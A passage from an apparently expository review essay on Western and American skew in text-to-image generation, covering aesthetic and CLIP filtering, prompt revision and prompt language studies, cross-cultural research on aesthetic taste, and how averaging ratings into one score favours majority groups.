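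A second experiment of this type had less neutral results. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used a neural network to edit 100 celebrity photographs, changing one of 40 facial attributes at a time. The edits that correlated most strongly with higher LAP scores were blond hair (0.37) and a pointy nose (0.35), followed by earrings and arched eyebrows. A moustache lowered the score. Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern. One could read the first two as European features, and the rest agree with the caption results for women. Pale skin, also among the 40 attributes, wasn't one of the five with the strongest effect. All these faces passed through a generative network, so Xu's warning about synthetic faces applies here too.

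Neither experiment can show whether LAP gives one group of people lower scores than another. Xu subtracts each original's score from the scores of its altered versions, which removes any difference between the originals. If LAP scored every portrait from Ghana half a point lower than every portrait from Norway, both sets could still produce the same inverted U. Xu did compare the curves of seven racial groups and found no reliable differences for LAP, but with only about 30 faces per group, the test would have detected only large differences. Changing lightness also does not alter hair or facial features. Studies that compare matched images of different people, such as *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), address race and gender in reward models more directly.

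Xu's results are even weaker evidence about art, as Xu acknowledges. All the images showed faces or bodies, whereas the museum question is why one kind of object scores below another. Changing a Benin bronze into an oil painting would also change other things about the image. A researcher could ask a generator to redraw one scene as a Mughal miniature, an ink landscape and a Dutch oil painting, but the scores might depend on how well the generator had learned each style.

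## Which stages of the system produce the Western skew?

Researchers can test whether a stage adds to the skew by changing only that stage and comparing the resulting images. They have done this for prompt revision and prompt language. The evidence on how developers select training images is less direct, because the experiments either used image-recognition models rather than image generators or did not measure cultural skew.

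Prompt revision can't be the only cause. The version of Stable Diffusion that Bianchi and colleagues tested in 2022 didn't rewrite prompts, but it still produced American front doors and backyards. That default must have come from the training images or from how the model learned from them.

### Web images and language filters

The case against web data rests mostly on counts, such as how often English captions name places in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. *GRADE* (2024) examines the link between training data and output for everyday objects such as cookies. It sampled 500 LAION captions for each object, used GPT-4o to discard those that revealed a feature such as the cookie's shape, and measured how varied the images paired with the remaining captions were. It attributes the low variety of generated images to the training data. Without retraining a generator on more varied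 images, however, the evidence shows only an association, and findings about cookie shapes are weak evidence about nationality.

Language filters narrow the data further. The LAION subset used to train the first Stable Diffusion contained only images with English captions. Such a filter also reduces coverage of some regions, since Spanish captions mention South America far more often than English ones do.

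In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an English-only filter by training versions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on different selections from Google's web dataset WebLI. Every version had the same design and processed 10 billion image-text pairs, and the team trained each one three times from different random starting points. The table gives the average share of images that each version labelled correctly.

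| Test | English captions only | Global, original captions | Global, captions translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household items in 63 countries) | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| ImageNet (general objects) | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |

The cleanest comparison is between the English-only version and the one with translated captions. Both were trained only on English text, so the differences between them must come from the pictures and what the captions describe. Global data improved landmark recognition by 5.6 percentage points and household item recognition by 1.4 points. The English-only version mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 points with English-only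 data and 27.4 points with translated global data.

By contrast, the English filter improved results on ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's images come from a few Western countries, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would think the filter helped.

These models recognise pictures but cannot generate them. A generator trained on the English-only selection would probably also draw the Milad Tower less accurately, because its training data would include fewer pictures of it. The recognition results are weaker evidence about defaults, because what a generator draws for "a kitchen" depends on the proportions of different kitchens in its data, whereas a recognition test measures only whether a model can identify a kitchen in Burundi. The small gain on household items is another reason not to assume that the language filter explains most of the American default.

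### CLIP filters

Developers also discard images that CLIP scores as a poor match for their captions. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. Like DataComp's makers, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest cosine similarity between image and text. They then compared the pairs they kept with the original set.

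In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. If $g$ is a group of images, its share after filtering is

$$P(g\mid \text{kept})=P(g)\,\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid g)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

The share of English captions therefore rose from 35.5% to about 57% (35.5% × 0.48 / 0.30), and only about 20% of captions in other languages must have passed. After English, the highest pass rates were mostly for Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French. Languages that were already rare tended to have the lowest rates, so the filter made the imbalance worse.

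The country-specific web domains with the highest pass rates were also mainly Western, and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western. Server locations showed a similar pattern, although they are a poor guide to where a photograph was taken.

Language probably explains much of this. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so a good Thai caption may fail only because it is in Thai. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gaps between regions shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Some differences remained, including one in favour of American and British news sites.

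The pattern was different for faces. The researchers took about 11,000 images with a single face and grouped the faces by how closely their CLIP embeddings matched those of reference photographs of people who had stated their race. The Asian group had the lowest pass rate, followed by the white, Latino and Black groups. White faces made up two-thirds of the images before filtering, so their dominance in this sample comes from the web rather than from CLIP filtering.

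The audit shows that the filter changes the mix of images in the data, but it can't fully explain why. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' images may come from websites with better descriptions, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour those images. They also didn't train generators on the filtered and unfiltered data, so the filter's effect on generated images remains an inference.

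### Aesthetic filters

No published experiment seems to have trained one generator with aesthetic filtering and another without it and then compared how they depict cultures, though a few come close. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares versions of Stable Diffusion 2 trained on an unfiltered collection of about a billion images and on a cleaned subset a quarter of that size. The training images' average aesthetic score was 5.00 in the full collection and 5.33 in the subset. The generated images' average score rose from 5.07 to 5.20, so roughly 40% of the difference in the training data carried over to the output.

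The generated pictures matched their prompts about as well after the cleaning as before. The researchers attribute this to the subset keeping enough common knowledge, although the cleaning had removed many duplicates and much "long-tail data", meaning rare subjects. Those subjects would probably include a Hardangerbunad or a bowl of banku, and losing them would hardly affect the score on a general test of prompt-following.

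*Alchemist* (2025) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning Stable Diffusion models on images that scorers selected for aesthetics and technical quality. Overly strict thresholds caused "significant content bias" in the selected images, and the resulting models followed prompts less well. The paper does not break this bias down by culture.

The audit by Taylor and colleagues examined LAP and the images it selects, but not the generators trained on those images, so the link from LAP to Western-looking output is an inference. For everyday scenes, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because LAP gave low scores to African museum pieces but not to web images with captions mentioning African communities. Aesthetic filtering could plausibly make a generator worse at depicting Kuba cloth without changing how American its kitchens look when the prompt names no country.

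A direct test would start with one large pool of captioned images and take three training sets of equal size from it:

1. a random sample;
2. the images with the highest LAP scores;
3. the images with the highest scores within each type, such as interiors, portraits, textiles and sculpture.

Researchers would then train the same generator on each set, using the same captions, the same number of steps and several random starting points. They would prompt every model both with and without country names, and ask people from those countries to rate the pictures. The sets must be equal in size because a smaller set contains fewer examples of rare subjects, whatever its aesthetic scores. If models trained on the random sample had a less American default than models trained on the highest-scoring set, aesthetic filtering would be a cause. Selecting the highest-scoring pictures within each type would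 show how much of the effect comes from a preference for certain types of picture.

The test doesn't need a full-sized model. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* compared training methods on a generator with about a billion parameters, using images of 256 by 256 pixels. Some companies also have the scores already. Tencent's engineers, for example, scored the whole filtered pool of images for *WeLM-Image*. The same design would work for tuning with a reward model, which could push a generator further towards images its scorer rates highly.

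### Prompt revision

The best causal evidence concerns prompt rewriting. Urman and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of 14 areas of life, such as housing, religion, policing and beauty. They wrote each prompt in English with no country named, and again in 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They sent all 8,960 resulting prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

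Their first measure, markedness, is the distance between a context's rewritten prompt and the one with no country, which was smallest for the United States:

$$M(p,c)=1-\cos\big(e(p,\varnothing),\,e(p,c)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original prompt, $c$ is the context, $\varnothing$ means no context, and $e$ is the embedding of the rewritten text. A living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio, so high markedness is not a fault in itself. The asymmetry matters because it shows which country's context leads the systems to change the text least.

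The other measure, flattening, looks at the words that the rewriting adds. A standard statistic called TF-IDF gives a high score to words that a system often adds for one context and rarely for others. Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that scores in the top quarter for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the context's ten highest-scoring words. Flattening is the average of the two:

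$$F(c)=\frac{\text{prevalence}(c)+\text{spread}(c)}{2}$$

The three Swiss contexts (German, French and Italian) scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. Distinctive words made up only 15–22% of the added vocabulary in the Swiss and Nordic contexts, but the systems used them almost everywhere. For example, a system added snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag to a request for a lawyer in Finland.

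The top of this ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues define flattening as high prevalence together with high spread, but their score is an ordinary average, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on the other. A context with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.54, ahead of one with 0.40 and 0.55, which scores 0.48. A geometric mean (the square root of the product) would reverse the order, with scores of 0.40 and 0.47. The robustness checks varied the number of words and the cut-off but not the type of average. Snow does appear in the Finnish lawyer's street, but the claim that a context is "flattened most" is less secure than the claim that it is "given the same few words most often".

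Many other contexts had narrow vocabularies. For Egypt, the systems often used words such as "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and DALL-E 3 placed the pyramids behind a person jogging along the Nile. It also added a koala to a portrait of an Australian opposition politician.

Rewriting can also diversify the people in a picture without diversifying the setting. For "a family", with no country named, DALL-E 3 specified an East Asian mother, a white father and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. It put them in a park with a checked blanket, sandwiches and a jug of lemonade, a picnic that could appear in an American advertisement.

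### Testing revision separately from the image model

Stereotypes in rewritten prompts could have little effect on the pictures if the image model would have drawn the same stereotypes anyway. To separate the effect of rewriting from that of the image model, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revisions of them to two open models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. They used only English prompts, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers analysed the descriptions.

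Revised prompts produced pictures further from the baseline than the original prompts did. The difference was statistically significant for all four countries with FLUX.2 and for all but India with SDXL. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. Words such as "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom, and "marigold" for India became distinctive only with the revised prompts. Since the image model was the same in both conditions, the revision must have caused the difference.

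The image models added some stereotypes of their own. Pictures of India included bindis, dhotis and curry even when the prompts weren't revised, and flattening scores were already high for the original prompts. Those scores aren't comparable with the ones for 31 contexts, however, because a word is more likely to be distinctive when there are only three other countries to compare with.

The study also tested only one rewriting model, the small GPT-5.4 nano, and its pictures came from open models instead of the commercial ones that normally receive the revisions. It compared short prompts with long ones, and any added detail moves a picture away from a plain baseline. The stereotypes could therefore come from this rewriter's choices or from asking for more detail in general. Testing equally long revisions that avoided national symbols would have shown which. The vision-language model might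 also have missed or exaggerated cultural details, although the researchers found no invented ones in the 150 descriptions they checked by hand.

A smaller experiment on Switzerland separated the effect of revising a prompt from the effect of changing its language. The open models received each prompt in three versions: translated into German, French or Italian; in English with "in Switzerland" added; and in the revised English. Revision changed the pictures substantially even when the prompt stayed in English, and added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". The Swiss German evaluator in *Back to the Communities* marked lederhosen down because they considered them Bavarian, so to that evaluator they were a mistake as well as a stereotype. Translation alone added mostly unrelated words, such as "billboard" and "stovetop".

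These tests show that prompt revision makes pictures of named countries more stereotyped, but not that it makes pictures more American when the prompt names no country. Such tests may also become harder for outside auditors to run. xAI's system stopped returning its revised prompts around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out.

Safety filters can skew the results at the same point in the process. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for mainland China and 50% for Russia, even after repeated attempts, but under 17% for the English-speaking contexts. GPT Image 1.5 showed no comparable skew, and Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts.

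### Farms in DALL-E 3

*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) found that prompt rewriting can change a picture's content even when national symbols aren't involved. The study used DALL-E 3 to generate 100 images for each of 48 prompts about farm animals. Half of the prompts included an instruction to use the text as it was, which usually stopped the rewriting.

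With prompt revision, "A dairy farm" produced cows on pasture every time, and 99% of the pig farm images were outdoors. Without revision, 60% of the dairy farm images and 96% of the pig farm images showed animals kept indoors. When asked for the reality of most farms, the generator still showed pasture in 94% of the dairy images. The added instruction did not stop these prompts from being revised, so they don't allow a clean comparison of results with and without revision.

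Prompts that named a country gave a more complicated result:

| Dairy farm in | Images with pasture, revised prompt | Images with pasture, unrevised prompt | Actual access to pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90–100% | 4% | Under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 90–100% | 6% | No current figure; a projection for 2025 gave 5% |
| New Zealand | 90–100% | 29% | 99% |

Prompt revision replaced a fairly accurate picture of US dairy farms with a romantic one. It made the New Zealand images more accurate, apparently by accident, because the rewriter added green fields to dairy farms everywhere. Without revision, most New Zealand cows appeared indoors, as on a Wisconsin farm. This is consistent with the image model having its own default based on American or European farms, though three countries are too few to establish it. Switching off revision would therefore make the US images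 more accurate but the New Zealand images less accurate.

The findings may not apply to ChatGPT today. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default in April 2025 and launched a newer system, Images 2.6, in November 2026.

### The language of the prompt

A user's language can affect the picture even if the meaning of the request stays the same. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, prompted seven open models for people of 171 cultural identities in 14 languages, for example "a photo of a German person" in Finnish. They then measured whether each image looked more like other images of that identity or more like other images from prompts in that language:

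$$\text{score}=\cos(\bar e_{\text{identity}},e)-\cos(\bar e_{\text{language}},e)$$

where $e$ is the image's embedding and each $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the images in question. A negative score means that the language had more influence than the identity. The average was negative for six of the seven models, and those six leaned strongly towards the language in at least two languages each. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, with trees in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's images. With Stable Diffusion 3, more than a fifth of the images from Amharic prompts showed arid or sandy scenes or bush.

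"Strongly" here describes roughly the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some would have qualified however small the effect was. The averages ranged only from −0.048 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the snowy forests are more convincing evidence than the scores.

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In its tests, plain nouns in local languages, such as the Turkish for "a traditional building", often produced culturally neutral or English-looking pictures. Adding a cultural description to the noun made the images easier to identify. Vision-language models then picked the correct culture from 15 options for 44% of AltDiffusion's images and 36% of PEA-Diffusion's.

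Shi and colleagues conclude that the models contain the cultural knowledge but plain prompts don't activate it. In one model, PEA-Diffusion, they found a few internal features that responded to cultural descriptions. Switching these off reduced the share of correct answers from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of random features reduced it only to 33%. This is good evidence that the model stores some cultural information in those features. But more than half of the images were still unidentifiable or misidentified even when the prompt described the culture, so missing knowledge probably matters as well.

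The two studies may agree better than they appear to. Both included AltDiffusion, a model trained on several languages. It was the only model in Holtermann and colleagues' test that mostly followed the meaning of the prompt, except in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it was not trained on. A model that handles a language well may treat the prompt like its English equivalent and produce the usual default image, while one that handles it poorly has little to use except the look of the words and produces whatever it associates with them. Holtermann and colleagues also examined two models layer by layer and found that the influence of the prompt's language grew in the later layers of the text encoder, so at least part of the problem arises there and not in the image generation that follows.

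Current systems respond less to language. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, gave six systems, including FLUX.2 dev and Google's Nano Banana 2, 960 prompts for social situations such as a teacher talking with students. Automatic judges looked for signs of six pairs of opposed values from Hofstede's model of national cultures, such as hierarchy and equality. Each system received a score between −1 and 1 for each pair:

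$$S=\frac{n_A-n_B}{n_A+n_B+n_{\text{both}}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the images that show only one of the two values, and $n_{\text{both}}$ those that show both.

Switching from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average across the systems. Changing the country named in an English prompt from the United States to China had a larger effect, raising the hierarchy score by 0.31 and lowering the individualism score by 0.22. Even then, most systems still leaned towards equality and individual choice. Scores for prompts that named no country were generally closer to the United States scores than to the China scores, which suggests that current systems still have some kind of American default.

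Values are harder to judge from an image than objects such as front doors. The main automatic method agreed with human reviewers on about 80% of judgments, in a check of only 20 images. A cheaper method gave the opposite result for one of the six pairs, tolerance of uncertainty. Images of cheerful people talking as equals might also reflect stock photography conventions more than American values. Lyu and colleagues tested some systems with their prompt rewriters switched on, so their results can't be attributed to a single stage.

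The rewriters may be one reason the prompt's language now matters less. In Urman and colleagues' data, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. If the image model receives only that text, it has no Finnish words to associate with snow, so any snow must come from the rewriter or the word "Finland". GPT Image 1.5 returned about half of its revisions in other languages, so the user's language can still affect its pictures directly.

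## Do people in different cultures disagree about what looks good?

A scorer trained on ratings from only a few countries is biased if people elsewhere would have rated the same images differently. Psychologists have found some differences of this kind between cultures, but also that people in the same culture disagree a great deal about what looks good.

### Viewers from East Asia and the West

The best-known cultural difference is how much of the surroundings people want in a picture. In *Culture and the Mind*, Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) review comparisons of museum art and of students' own pictures. East Asian landscape paintings had a higher horizon than Western ones, leaving room for more of the scene, and East Asian portraits showed the sitter smaller. Students followed much the same pattern when they drew landscapes and took photographs. When they chose between portrait photographs,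 East Asians preferred a small figure with a wide background, and North Americans preferred a person who filled most of the frame.

The choice between photographs matters most for scorers because it measures what people like rather than how they have learned to draw. A scorer trained on ratings from people who prefer close portraits would give lower scores to photographs of a small figure in a large room. However, the review gives only the direction of these differences, not their size, so we can't tell from it how many East Asians prefer the close-up.

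These habits seem to be learned. By the age of nine, most children in both Canada and Japan understood the concept of a horizon, but the Japanese children placed it higher and drew more objects. Contact between cultures also changes artistic conventions. In research described by the Japanese Psychological Association (2025), Western artists raised the horizon in their landscapes during the nineteenth-century fashion for Japanese art. Japanese artists lowered theirs when Western methods entered art teaching, though most of these shifts were temporary.

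In *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2016) asked Chinese and Western participants to rate traditional paintings from both cultures. The Chinese participants gave higher scores to the Chinese paintings, while the Western participants tended to prefer the Western ones. This is fairly direct support for the complaint about narrow rater pools, since a scorer trained on either group alone would probably favour that group's art. However, both groups preferred landscapes to scenes with people.

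Cultures can share a preference about faces but differ in how strong it is. PsyPost's *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men's faces* reports that British and Japanese participants both generally preferred feminine features to masculine ones, in men's faces as well as women's, but that the preference was stronger among the Japanese participants. A scorer trained on British ratings would correctly predict that Japanese users prefer feminine features but underestimate how strongly they do.

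### Splitting taste into shared and private parts

When two people disagree about a picture, one of them may simply have been careless. To separate lasting differences in taste from careless answers, Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart. The method treats a rating as a sum:

$$y_{ijt}=\mu+a_i+b_j+p_{ij}+e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the rating that person $j$ gives image $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ is how far the image stands above or below that average for people in general, which is shared taste. The term $b_j$ is how generous the person is with marks. Private taste is $p_{ij}$, the person's lasting liking or dislike for that particular image, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one week to the next. The private share of taste is then

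$$\text{private share}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

If everyone rates one portrait two points above another, the gap counts as shared taste. Private taste is consistent individual disagreement, as when Maria alone reverses the order and does so again a week later. The formula leaves out differences in people's average ratings, because a low average may mean only that someone uses the scale strictly. Counting those differences as private taste would raise the private share.

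Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, mostly students in Vienna, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. About half of them rated according to their own taste. For this group, the private variance was 1.342 for the paintings and 0.677 for the faces, and the shared variance was 0.460 and 1.179. The private shares were therefore

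$$\frac{1.342}{1.342+0.460}=0.74\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.677}{0.677+1.179}=0.36$$

Two other studies found a similar gap between art and other subjects. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed ratings that Germine and colleagues had collected from Australian twins. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared preferences for faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks. Its agreement figures, as given in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, measure how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's.

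| Subject | Private share (Leder and colleagues) | Individual part of all variance (Bignardi and colleagues) | Match with other people's average (Vessel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.36 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Landscapes or other scenes | Not tested | 35% | 0.60 |
| Architecture | Not tested | Not tested | 0.38–0.40 |
| Art or abstract images | 0.74 | 69% | 0.31 |

High numbers mean disagreement in the first two columns of figures and agreement in the last. The three measures aren't interchangeable, but people agreed least about art on all of them. It is less clear whether people agree more about faces or scenes. Vessel and colleagues found more agreement about faces, while the twins agreed more about scenes.

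The private share also depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Hönekopp's three experiments gave private shares of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.44 for faces. When he kept only the faces with middling average scores, the share rose to 0.84, and when he kept only the most and least attractive ones, it fell to 0.35. Private taste had hardly changed in absolute terms, but the middling faces had similar average scores, which left much less for people to agree about. This may also be why Wu and colleagues' contractors agreed more about bad pictures than about decent ones.

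A reliable average doesn't mean that people agree. If $r$ is the typical correlation between two people's ratings, the reliability of the average of $n$ people is roughly

$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of a set of images had a reliability of 0.976, although one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. Even if that correlation were only 0.10, averaging the ratings of 80 people would give a reliability of 0.90. High reliability means that another sample from the same population would give nearly the same average, but it doesn't show how people in a different country would rate the images.

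### Variation within and between countries

For faces, differences within a country appear to be much larger than differences between countries. Hönekopp's first experiment used 31 white participants in Germany and only white faces. The second used 10 Asian, 11 Black and 10 white participants, with faces from all three groups. None of the Asian or Black participants had been born in Germany. The private share rose from 0.49 to 0.56, and some of that increase may have come from the greater variety of faces. It should have risen sharply if culture were the main source of disagreement.

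On a seven-point scale, faces received an average rating of 3.5 from participants of their own race and 3.3 from participants of other races. This difference is about a quarter of the standard deviation between faces. However, the sample was small, and the experiment may understate the differences between people who have never left their home countries, because the foreign participants had spent an average of two years in Germany.

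Americans also disagree a good deal with one another. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) found pictures with nearly the same average score but very different spreads of opinion among American raters. Pictures of a bookshop and a farmhouse got mostly middling scores, while those of a bull terrier, a plate of tacos and an abstract painting got many high and many low ones. So did a picture of a coral reef, which shows that people don't agree about every natural scene.

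In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall asked 165 people in the United States to choose between the photographs in each of a series of pairs. The photographs already had average aesthetic scores from other raters, and those scores correctly predicted between 29% and 58% of each participant's answers. Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict whose answers would match the scores. Together with image features, these traits explained only 2.3% of the mismatches.

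It would be a mistake to conclude that the raters' nationality hardly matters. Private taste can be split further into a part that people in the same country share, $c$, and a part that is purely individual, $u$. When a scorer learns from the average of $n$ raters from one country, that average departs from worldwide taste with a variance of

$$\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}$$

Suppose that 10% of the variance in private taste is national and 90% is individual. Averaging many raters' scores cancels most of their individual quirks but keeps whatever the raters have in common. With 210 raters, the average number for a photograph in AVA, all from one country, the individual part shrinks from 90 to about 0.4 while the national part stays at 10, so nationality accounts for about 96% of what remains. Differences between countries can therefore be small compared with differences between neighbours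 and still bias a scorer, though the bias would also be small.

Nationality may well account for more of the variation in taste in art than in faces, since the Chinese and Western participants each favoured their own tradition. But individuals also differ most in their taste in art, so these results don't show whether national or individual variation is greater.

### The most wanted paintings

In 1993 the Russian-born artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid hired a polling firm to ask about 1,000 Americans what they liked in a painting, including their favourite colours, subjects and sizes. From the answers they painted *America's Most Wanted*, a mostly blue landscape with a lake, deer, a family, George Washington and a hippopotamus. The artists repeated the exercise in more than a dozen countries, including China, Kenya, Turkey and Iceland. Most of the paintings were similar landscapes,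 with water, trees, people and animals. The Dutch painting, which was abstract, was an exception.

The philosopher Denis Dutton explained this by evolution in *The Art Instinct* (2009). He argued that early humans who preferred open grassland with scattered trees, water and game were more likely to survive, and that their descendants inherited the preference. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) also lists open views, water and signs of human use as landscape features that people generally like.

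The philosopher and art critic Arthur Danto had already proposed a simpler explanation in an essay on the project, which was that people all over the world had seen the same sort of calendars. The Kenyan painting looked rather like a nineteenth-century view of the Hudson Valley, and Danto thought that people had learned from printed pictures what a painting should look like. Dutton answered that calendar makers print such scenes because people already like them.

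Evidence from people who had seen few such pictures would help settle this. Dutton drew on an experiment by Balling and Falk (1982), in which American eight-year-olds preferred photographs of savanna to those of forest and desert, although they had not lived in a savanna. Falk and Balling later found a preference for savanna among people from Nigeria's rainforest belt too. These results support Dutton's view, but the children and the Nigerians may have seen pictures of open country.

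In their twin study, Bignardi and colleagues found that genes partly explain how typical a person's taste in faces and scenes is, but found no such effect for abstract images. These results are about differences between people, so they help little in assessing Dutton's theory, which is about what nearly everyone shares.

The paintings are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The same two artists painted all of them, working only from answers about ingredients. Danto asks in the title of his essay whether a painting can be the most wanted even if nobody wants it. This could happen, because people who like blue, lakes and historical figures separately may dislike them on one canvas. The most common answer also need not be a majority answer. Blue came first in the United States with 44%, so most Americans named another colour or none. Every country could have the same most common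 answer even if most people in each preferred something else.

On either explanation, the high scores that LAP gives landscapes would match popular taste in many countries. If Dutton is right, Kenyan raters would have much the same preference without any Western influence. But if Danto is right, their preference today would come from earlier exposure to Western pictures, so agreement between Kenyan and American raters would not show that the scorer is culturally neutral.

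### Whose ratings should count?

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives a reason not to count everyone's ratings equally. He thought that beauty depends on human feeling, but that some people judge it better than others. His ideal critics have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard. He illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste the same wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found inside.

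On Hume's view, the plain average of a photo site's votes has no special authority, and screening raters, as Ma and colleagues did for HPSv3, is an improvement. But their candidates had to agree with professional artists, which is a weaker test than the key in the barrel because the artists may share a prejudice. Hume's conditions also make competence specific to a tradition. A skilled wedding photographer who has never compared ink paintings lacks the practice to judge one. Hume also accepted that good critics may differ because of temperament or the customs of their age and country, without any of them being wrong. Averaging their rankings would produce one that none of them need accept.

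Pierre Bourdieu doubted that expert taste could be neutral. In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist used surveys of about 1,200 people in France to argue that taste follows upbringing, education and class, and that people use it to mark their social position. When asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, people with little schooling tended to choose ones such as a sunset or a first communion. Those with more education were more likely to say that cabbages or tree bark could make a beautiful picture, and to find the sunset trite. Goree and colleagues quote a similar argument from the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, that standards of taste tend to reflect the preferences of people who already have cultural authority.

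If Bourdieu is right, an average rating partly reflects which social groups supplied the ratings, and replacing amateurs with experts only changes the group. Goree and colleagues' results give this little support, since education did not predict whose choices matched the existing scores. However, they recruited mostly through a university mailing list, which would have left out much of the class range that Bourdieu studied. A developer who recruited graduates in thirty countries would have the same problem, because the raters would still come largely from one part of each society.

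## What is lost when one score stands for everyone's taste?

Suppose that two groups rate three pictures out of 10, and a system then picks the one with the highest average.

| Picture | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, equal groups | Average, group 1 supplies 80% of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With equal groups the system picks C, which is neither group's favourite. With 80% of raters in group 1 it picks A every time, and group 2 always gets a picture it rates 3. A much smaller majority would do. If $p$ is group 1's share of the raters, A beats C when

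$$9p+3(1-p)>6.5,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{7}{12}\approx 0.58$$

C would be a sensible choice for a single poster in a hallway that both groups use. But a generator makes a new picture for every request, so it could give each group the picture that group rates 9. Compared with that, everyone loses 2.5 points when C wins, and group 2 loses 6 points when A wins.

A scorer trained on choices between pairs of pictures has even less information, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference is. If the groups were the same size, every pair would split evenly and all three pictures would get the same score. If group 1 made up just 51% of the raters, A would get the highest score.

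In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), the team at Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, imagines one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Merging their preferences gives a result "not biased enough to make either party happy". The team thinks pooled data is useful for lettering and anatomy, where there is a right answer, but objects to merging preferences about style. The two users in its example need not come from different cultures, but averaging works the same way when the groups are countries.

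Krea still uses single scores, though. Its technical report on a later model, Krea 2 (2026), describes a general aesthetic reward model as the main component driving the last stage of training. For an earlier stage, all the human judgments came from people in the company who knew the model well. This avoids a bland average by relying on the taste of a much smaller group.

### How a score changes the pictures

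Instead of tuning a generator's weights, developers can adjust the random noise from which a picture starts. A method called ReNO does this in small steps, each of which aims to raise a total $J$:

$$J(\varepsilon)=\lambda\,R(x)+K(\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon+\eta\,\nabla J(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the current noise, $x$ is the picture the generator makes from it for the user's prompt, and $R(x)$ is the picture's score. The gradient $\nabla J$ gives the change in the noise that raises $J$ fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. A positive $\lambda$ raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

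If ReNO used LAP as its score, it would steer an image of a kitchen for a user in Lagos and an image of a dog for a user in Lyon toward the same aesthetic preferences.

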